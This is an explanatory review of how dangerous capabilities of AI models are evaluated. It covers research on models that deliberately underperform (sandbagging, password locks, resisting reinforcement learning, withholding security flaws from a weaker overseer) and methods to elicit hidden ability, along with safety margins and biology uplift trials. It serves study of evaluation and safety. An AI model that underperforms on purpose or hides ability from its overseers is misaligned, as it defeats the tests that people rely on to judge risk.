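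*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared more methods and added a tougher kind of lock that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. Prompting was enough to recover hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks with the tougher lock, only further training worked. Many tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple-choice, while real harm usually requires long pieces of work, so evidence that prompting brings out a model's full ability on multiple-choice tests doesn't show that it will do so on longer tasks.

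Hofstätter and colleagues also found that ordinary steering, which Angell and colleagues used to make models answer harmfully, did not work. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, have since overturned part of that result. They compare the model's activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it underperforms, and find the direction v in which the two differ. If h is the current activity and t is the honest value along v, they replace h with

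h − (h · v)v + tv

This replaces the activity along v with the honest value. In one model, the activity along v was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked, and accuracy jumped only once it passed about 30. Adding too little, or setting it to zero, therefore had almost no effect, which explains why ordinary steering can fail.

The method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. However, the researchers used the password to obtain the honest activity, and a real tester would have to find honest answers some other way. The method also failed on the tougher lock from *The Elicitation Game*, and on programming it worked mostly in models that specialise in code.

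An elicitation method that works on some sandbagging models can fail on others. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that randomly changing a sandbagging model's weights often improved its scores, while doing the same to an ordinary model made it worse. Le and colleagues found that noise injection failed on all eleven of their models. Fine-tuning has a better record, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted method.

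#### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams at AISI and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests, and the other team had to identify them. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly identified all three of the others as sandbagging.

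The investigators were then allowed to train the models, and training on one correct example of the task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, because training sometimes improved the honest models too. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to catch a dishonest model, but a developer who wants an upper bound on ability can train every model and use the higher score, without knowing whether any of them was sandbagging.

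The example had to come from the test itself. Neither training on other tasks nor training the model to stop refusing helped. A developer who removes refusals with general training and then runs a biology test has therefore not ruled out sandbagging on it.

#### How far the results apply to real models

These experiments are the best available evidence about r, but they don't give a precise value. Even if a method unlocks all eleven models tested, its true success rate could be as low as 76%, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes the eleven are a random sample of the ways models hold back, but they all had the same kind of lock. Taylor and colleagues warn that locks researchers install may be easier to remove than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals.

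Finke and colleagues built a harder case, a model that reports simple security flaws in software but withholds ones that a weaker overseer would miss. Prompting recovered none of the withheld answers, and brief training on unrelated text recovered very few. The model stopped withholding answers soon after the researchers began training it on the task itself, which supports the advice to use examples from the test in question.

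Their results also show that training can hide an ability. Before the researchers added any lock, the original model found 71% of the harder flaws. After the same kinds of training they used for elicitation, which relied on a weaker model's writing, the original model found only 24% to 32%. A tester who saw only the lower scores might mistake the damage from training for the model's natural limit. Testers should therefore keep the highest score from any method, not the score from the method they consider strongest.

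Both kinds of training also have a weakness that better technique may not fix. Supervised fine-tuning needs correct examples, and nobody can write them for a skill that exceeds human ability. Finke and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so in cyber security this limit is already close. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples when a computer can check whether an attack worked, but it can reinforce only what the model tries. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models could resist reinforcement learning after researchers deliberately trained them to.

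### A worst-case test of a model with public weights

Wallace and colleagues made an unusually thorough attempt to match an attacker's effort. In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone could download. Its refusals offered little lasting protection because users could retrain it, so the researchers studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it.

The researchers played the role of an attacker with expert staff, suitable data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, gave them tools such as a web browser, and tried several ways of using repeated attempts.

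The resulting models mostly scored below o3, then a leading OpenAI model, although the biology version roughly matched o3 on a set of outside tests. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The biology version was at most slightly ahead of other downloadable models. The extra training made little difference in hacking, where most of the remaining failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too soon, that more hacking training was unlikely to fix. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

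This is much better evidence than a test of the released version would have been, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may still have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. Their training dataset was fairly small, their agent software was simple, and they did not try to put back the hazardous material OpenAI filtered out of the model's original training data.

The conclusion also depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3. Stein-Perlman points out that o3 matched or clearly outperformed human experts on three of the four biology tests that OpenAI reported, and did well on the fourth. OpenAI did not explain why it still judged o3 to be below the threshold. If that judgement was wrong, a score slightly below o3's is weak evidence that a model is below the threshold.

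Comparing a new model with other downloadable models can miss a gradual increase in danger, because each release may add only a little but a long series of them could add a great deal. Wallace and colleagues make this point and advise developers to consider the absolute risk as well.

### What developers promise and what critics find

Few developers commit to elicitation this thorough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how its elicitation would be thorough enough, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero.

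The companies did worse on allowing for improvements that arrive after a test. Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest score, 50%, and seven of the twelve scored 10% or less. Microsoft promised to retest its models at least every six months to account for new training methods and tools. No company scored above 25% on letting outsiders examine or contribute to its test methods.

These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Some of the policies have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a substantial rewrite of Anthropic's policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has sections on regular risk reports and external review of those reports.

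Stein-Perlman reviewed companies' reports on particular models and found that companies with good commitments on elicitation did not always do it well. Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from its Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of a test of AI research, while METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic had warned that the two scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain the difference. The newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests, so changing the tester seemed to affect the score ten times as much as changing the model.

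Stein-Perlman picked these examples because they were bad, so they do not show how common such problems are. Companies published too little for an outsider to find out. Stein-Perlman's more basic complaint is that companies rarely stated in advance which result would lead them to call a model dangerous. Without such a threshold, a reader cannot judge whether the conclusion follows from the scores, even if the elicitation was excellent.

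Reporting has since improved in at least one respect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows scores at several levels of reasoning effort, much like the capability curves that AISI recommends.

### Safety margins

OpenAI's policy treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that the whole point of these tests is to find an upper bound. A safety margin is one way to get from the lower bound to an estimate of the upper one. The developer adds an allowance to the score and treats the model as safe only if the total stays below the danger threshold:

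score + ability the testers missed + improvement before the next test < threshold

Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 60% and the model scores 30%. Based on similar tests, the developer expects that better elicitation would have added 10 points, and that new tools and methods will add another 10 every six months. If the next test is in six months, the projected score is 50%, which is below the threshold, so the model passes. If the next test is in 18 months, the projected score is 70% and the model does not pass.

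Testing more often therefore allows a smaller margin, but only if the developer can still act on the results. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it has published the weights, it can do neither, so the margin has to cover every improvement people make for as long as they use the model. AISI suggests that elicitation experiments might help forecast such improvements, since the most elaborate methods now may later become ordinary.

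It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. A margin of 10 or even 50 points would not have covered GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100%. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that a model will always show a milder form of a dangerous ability first. If both forms appear together, a developer waiting for the milder one will get no warning. Testers can best justify a margin when they have a long record of how much scores on similar tasks rose after the first test, which they won't have for a new kind of ability.

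### Precaution and its limits

If no margin seems reliable, a developer can treat the model as dangerous until there is good evidence that it is not. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its policy. OpenAI had been willing to infer inability from failure a month earlier, when it placed GPT-5.6 below that level partly because the model had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help.

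The case for precaution is that a company can later remove unnecessary safeguards, whereas nobody can undo a successful attack. But OpenAI reports that its safeguards for the most capable version of GPT-5.6, which block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those for earlier models, also get in the way of legitimate users. Some of those users are trying to find and fix the same flaws that an attacker would exploit.

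Critics of precaution can also reply that testers can never finish ruling a capability out, because they can always try one more prompt or train the model for another month. With enough effort, testers could make almost any model pass. They could train an old, weak model on thousands of worked solutions, or write the dangerous instructions into the prompt and ask the model to repeat them. If success under unlimited elicitation were enough to call a model dangerous, almost every model would count as dangerous and the label would be useless.

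Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is not reasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, a tester who wants to know whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French dictionary into the prompt. Testers can check whether a prompt supplies the capability by giving the same prompt to a weaker model known to lack the skill. If the weaker model also succeeds, most of the ability probably came from the testers.

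The reply is therefore a good argument against unlimited elicitation, but it does not justify trying less hard than a likely attacker would. The limit also differs between models. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their definition excludes abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out, which is reasonable only if attackers cannot fine-tune the model. A developer's claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability could therefore be correct while the weights are secret but become false if they leak.

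## When does unreliability limit the harm a model can do?

Sometimes a model fails a task even though the answer key is right and the testers have tried hard to get it to succeed. Somebody who relied on that model for a harmful project would run into the same failures. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because most of them ask short questions and mark each answer separately. Building a weapon requires getting a long series of steps right, often with nobody to point out which one went wrong.

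An unreliable model could score well on a dangerous capability evaluation and still be of little use to an attacker. How likely this is depends on the threat model, because an error rate that stops one attacker can hardly slow another.

### Steps, checks and retries

Suppose a project has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the project fail. If the mistakes are independent, the project succeeds with probability p^n. With 20 steps and p = 0.9, that is about 12%.

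Now suppose the user can tell whether each step worked and can try it up to three times. A step then fails only if all three tries fail, which happens once in 1,000 cases. The 20-step project succeeds with probability 0.999^20, or about 98%, even though the model still fails one try in ten.

Retries help only with mistakes that somebody notices. If the user notices a share v of the mistakes and never mistakes a success for a failure, a step with up to three tries succeeds with probability

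p × (1 + (1 − p)v + (1 − p)²v²)

For 20 steps at 90% each, this gives:

| Share of mistakes noticed | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 79% |
| All | 98% |

An attacker may also be able to repeat the whole project. If one attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^50).

The assumption of independence matters a great deal because failures often share a cause. A model might succeed in 5% of attempts on average because it can always break into one computer system in 20 and never into the other 19. Fifty attempts on one randomly chosen system would then still have only a 5% chance of success. An attacker who doesn't mind which system they break into could try 50 different ones, and would again have about a 92% chance of at least one success.

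Retries within a step have the same weakness. Suppose half of the model's 10% error rate comes from false beliefs that it repeats on every try. Three tries per step would then raise the project's chance of success to about 36% instead of 98%. Asking another copy of the model may not help either. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that agents built on the same model may fail together, although there is little evidence on this from systems in use.

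When nobody checks the steps, however, a project can be more likely to succeed if failures share a cause. If the model gets all 20 steps right in 90% of projects and all of them wrong in the rest, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and so does the whole project. Multiplying the steps' success rates, which assumes they fail independently, would give only 12%.

### How reliable the model has to be

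The success rate an attacker needs also changes what a time horizon means. With the curve that METR fits, the longest task on which a model should achieve a success rate of s is

h × ((1 − s)/s)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, as before. For a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and β equal to 1, the results are:

| Success rate required | Length of task for a human expert |
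|---|---|
| 98% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 5% | 152 hours |

METR points out that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts may need only a 5% chance of success on each. The same model is therefore good enough for the attacker on tasks more than 900 times as long as those it can do with 98% reliability.

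The top and bottom rows are extrapolations, so they are only rough estimates. METR's curve has only two fitted parameters, so even its 20% and 80% horizons are not measured fully independently of the 50% horizon.

METR usually quotes the 50% horizon, while AISI uses 80% for its cyber tasks. Neither suits every threat model. Both are probably too strict for a criminal who can keep retrying a break-in, and make the model look less dangerous than it is. Even 80% may be too lenient for someone who has only one batch of material and cannot tell whether a step has worked. The choice seems to matter less for the trend, since AISI estimated in November 2025 that horizons were doubling every eight months by either standard.

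### Who can work around the errors

Whether a model's errors protect anyone depends mainly on whether the attacker can notice them, whether another attempt is cheap, and whether a skilled person is there to correct them. Some typical cases are:

| Situation | Can the attacker notice errors? | Is another attempt cheap? | Is a skilled person there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals testing an attack on their own copy of some software | Usually, and quickly | Yes | Often |
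| The same criminals attacking a well-defended live network | Often | No, a failure may raise the alarm | Often |
| A novice working alone in a laboratory | Often late or not at all | No | No |
| An experienced scientist in a laboratory | More often | No | Yes |

Unreliability gives the least protection in the first case and the most in the third.

An attacker writing software has many chances to correct mistakes, because a program runs or crashes within seconds. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. But the network had no defenders, and the exercise began with the attacker already inside it. A real company's defenders might have stopped the attacker after the first failed attempt.

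A skilled attacker can also take over when the model gets stuck. Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason cyber tests may understate the risk, since a test records a failure even when a person could easily have got past the obstacle.

In biology, feedback is slower and harder to interpret. OpenAI says AI has made its most visible progress in fields such as mathematics, where people can check an idea without an experiment. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes ordinary laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Much of this work also depends on practical skill, which a text-based model cannot exercise for the user. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, has a coffee-making time horizon of about two minutes.

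A test of real laboratory decisions gives some idea of how much a skilled person could add to a model's work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents a laboratory's records as they stood at 20 points in past projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. An experienced scientist could often supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not.

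The 41% is a rather harsh measure. The criteria came from what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for making a different but sensible choice. The makers also reworked tasks that a model had passed too easily, which is a mild form of searching for failures.

A model can contribute a good deal when a laboratory carries out the experiments. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 try to make a standard laboratory procedure more efficient. Over several rounds of experiments, the model introduced a new mechanism.

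### Trials with novices at a computer

The most direct way to find out whether a model's errors stop a novice is to give some novices a model and others only the internet. The difference in their results is called uplift. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured it in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, with 57 people and eight sets of biology problems that are relevant to weapons but need only a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for some of the problems. Ten participants without a scientific background switched between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific training and could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without models.

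Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with models scored higher than experts without them on three of the four test sets that allowed a comparison. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts without models scored 22%.

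Even so, the models often did better alone. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. The models' own score would have greatly overstated how well these novices could do with their help. But on questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, novices using models scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%.

The study has some weaknesses, but they alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. The participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. On one long task, participants with models did no better than those without, possibly because everybody had received the key scientific paper.

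In other trials, participants planned an attack without doing any laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial with 15 teams that found no significant uplift, and a 2025 trial by Anthropic in which participants' results were 2.53 times as good with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as good with Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten, so the exact ratios mean little.

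The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent planning trial that compared novices using a new model, Beam, with novices using an existing one, Kimi K3. The Beam group scored lower, but the trial was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Such a comparison can suggest whether releasing a new model adds to the danger from models people already have, but not how much either model helps novices.

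### Trials with novices in the laboratory

A plan that looks correct in writing can still fail in the laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which a novice working alone could not count on.

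*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. In it, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the work of making a virus. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, but they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The judges did not know which group had produced each result.

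The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by about three-quarters.

There were signs of a modest benefit in the individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

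So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

#### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that novices lack practical skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those who had models thought less of them as the weeks passed. Another is that participants did not know how to use the models well. Their training lasted four hours, and 40% never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have helped.

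The models were also wrong quite often. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues published a new analysis of the conversations and laboratory notebooks from one of the tasks, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The notebooks showed that, of the 60 people with models who had requested materials for the task, only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly, which implied a success rate about half as high and seemed to show that most of them failed at the practical work.

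The true success rate for the practical work may be lower than 41%, because the people who chose well may also have been more careful in the lab. Even so, the analysis shows why unlimited attempts did not help the others. Somebody who repeats a procedure with the wrong materials will fail every time, and a novice has little chance of working out why. Other errors are easier to notice. In preparations for the Los Alamos study, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

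Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that 2025 models made, and cope better with badly worded questions. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, so the poor results of 2025 are weak evidence that novices will fail with a current model.

### What the trials imply about test scores

By the time of the laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3, but it did not noticeably help them finish. A model can therefore beat experts on a written test without enabling novices to do expert laboratory work.

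The result surprised people who knew the field. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents expected 12% of participants to complete the central tasks without models and 27% with them. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people have since lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat.

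This is the best evidence that tests overestimate danger, and a good reason not to treat a high score as proof that novices could make a weapon. Companies used to rely on low scores to help rule out the risk, but models now beat experts on most of the tests, according to the METR post.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) infers from the trials that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is probably right, but the headline figures of 4.16 and 1.4 exaggerate the difference because the first compares odds and the second compares success rates. The trials also differed in their tasks, participants and models.

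The laboratory trial was easier than a real project in that the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous piece of work. It was harder in that participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker might also spend months learning to use the models, or have better tools built on top of them. According to the METR post, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect in the real world.

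Bengio and colleagues reach the same conclusion about tests of biological and chemical risk in general. Thorough studies of how AI affects weapons development are rare and expensive, and laws and treaties limit what researchers may try, so they often use harmless substitute tasks. Developers sometimes withhold the results because they are sensitive. Substitute tasks can overstate the danger by leaving out obstacles such as obtaining equipment and regulated materials. But most evaluations examine one AI tool at a time, which can understate what someone could do by combining several.

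Experts also disagree about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes skilled people more efficient. The laboratory trials cannot settle this, because all their participants were novices. An experienced biologist might well have recognised that the advice many of them followed was wrong.
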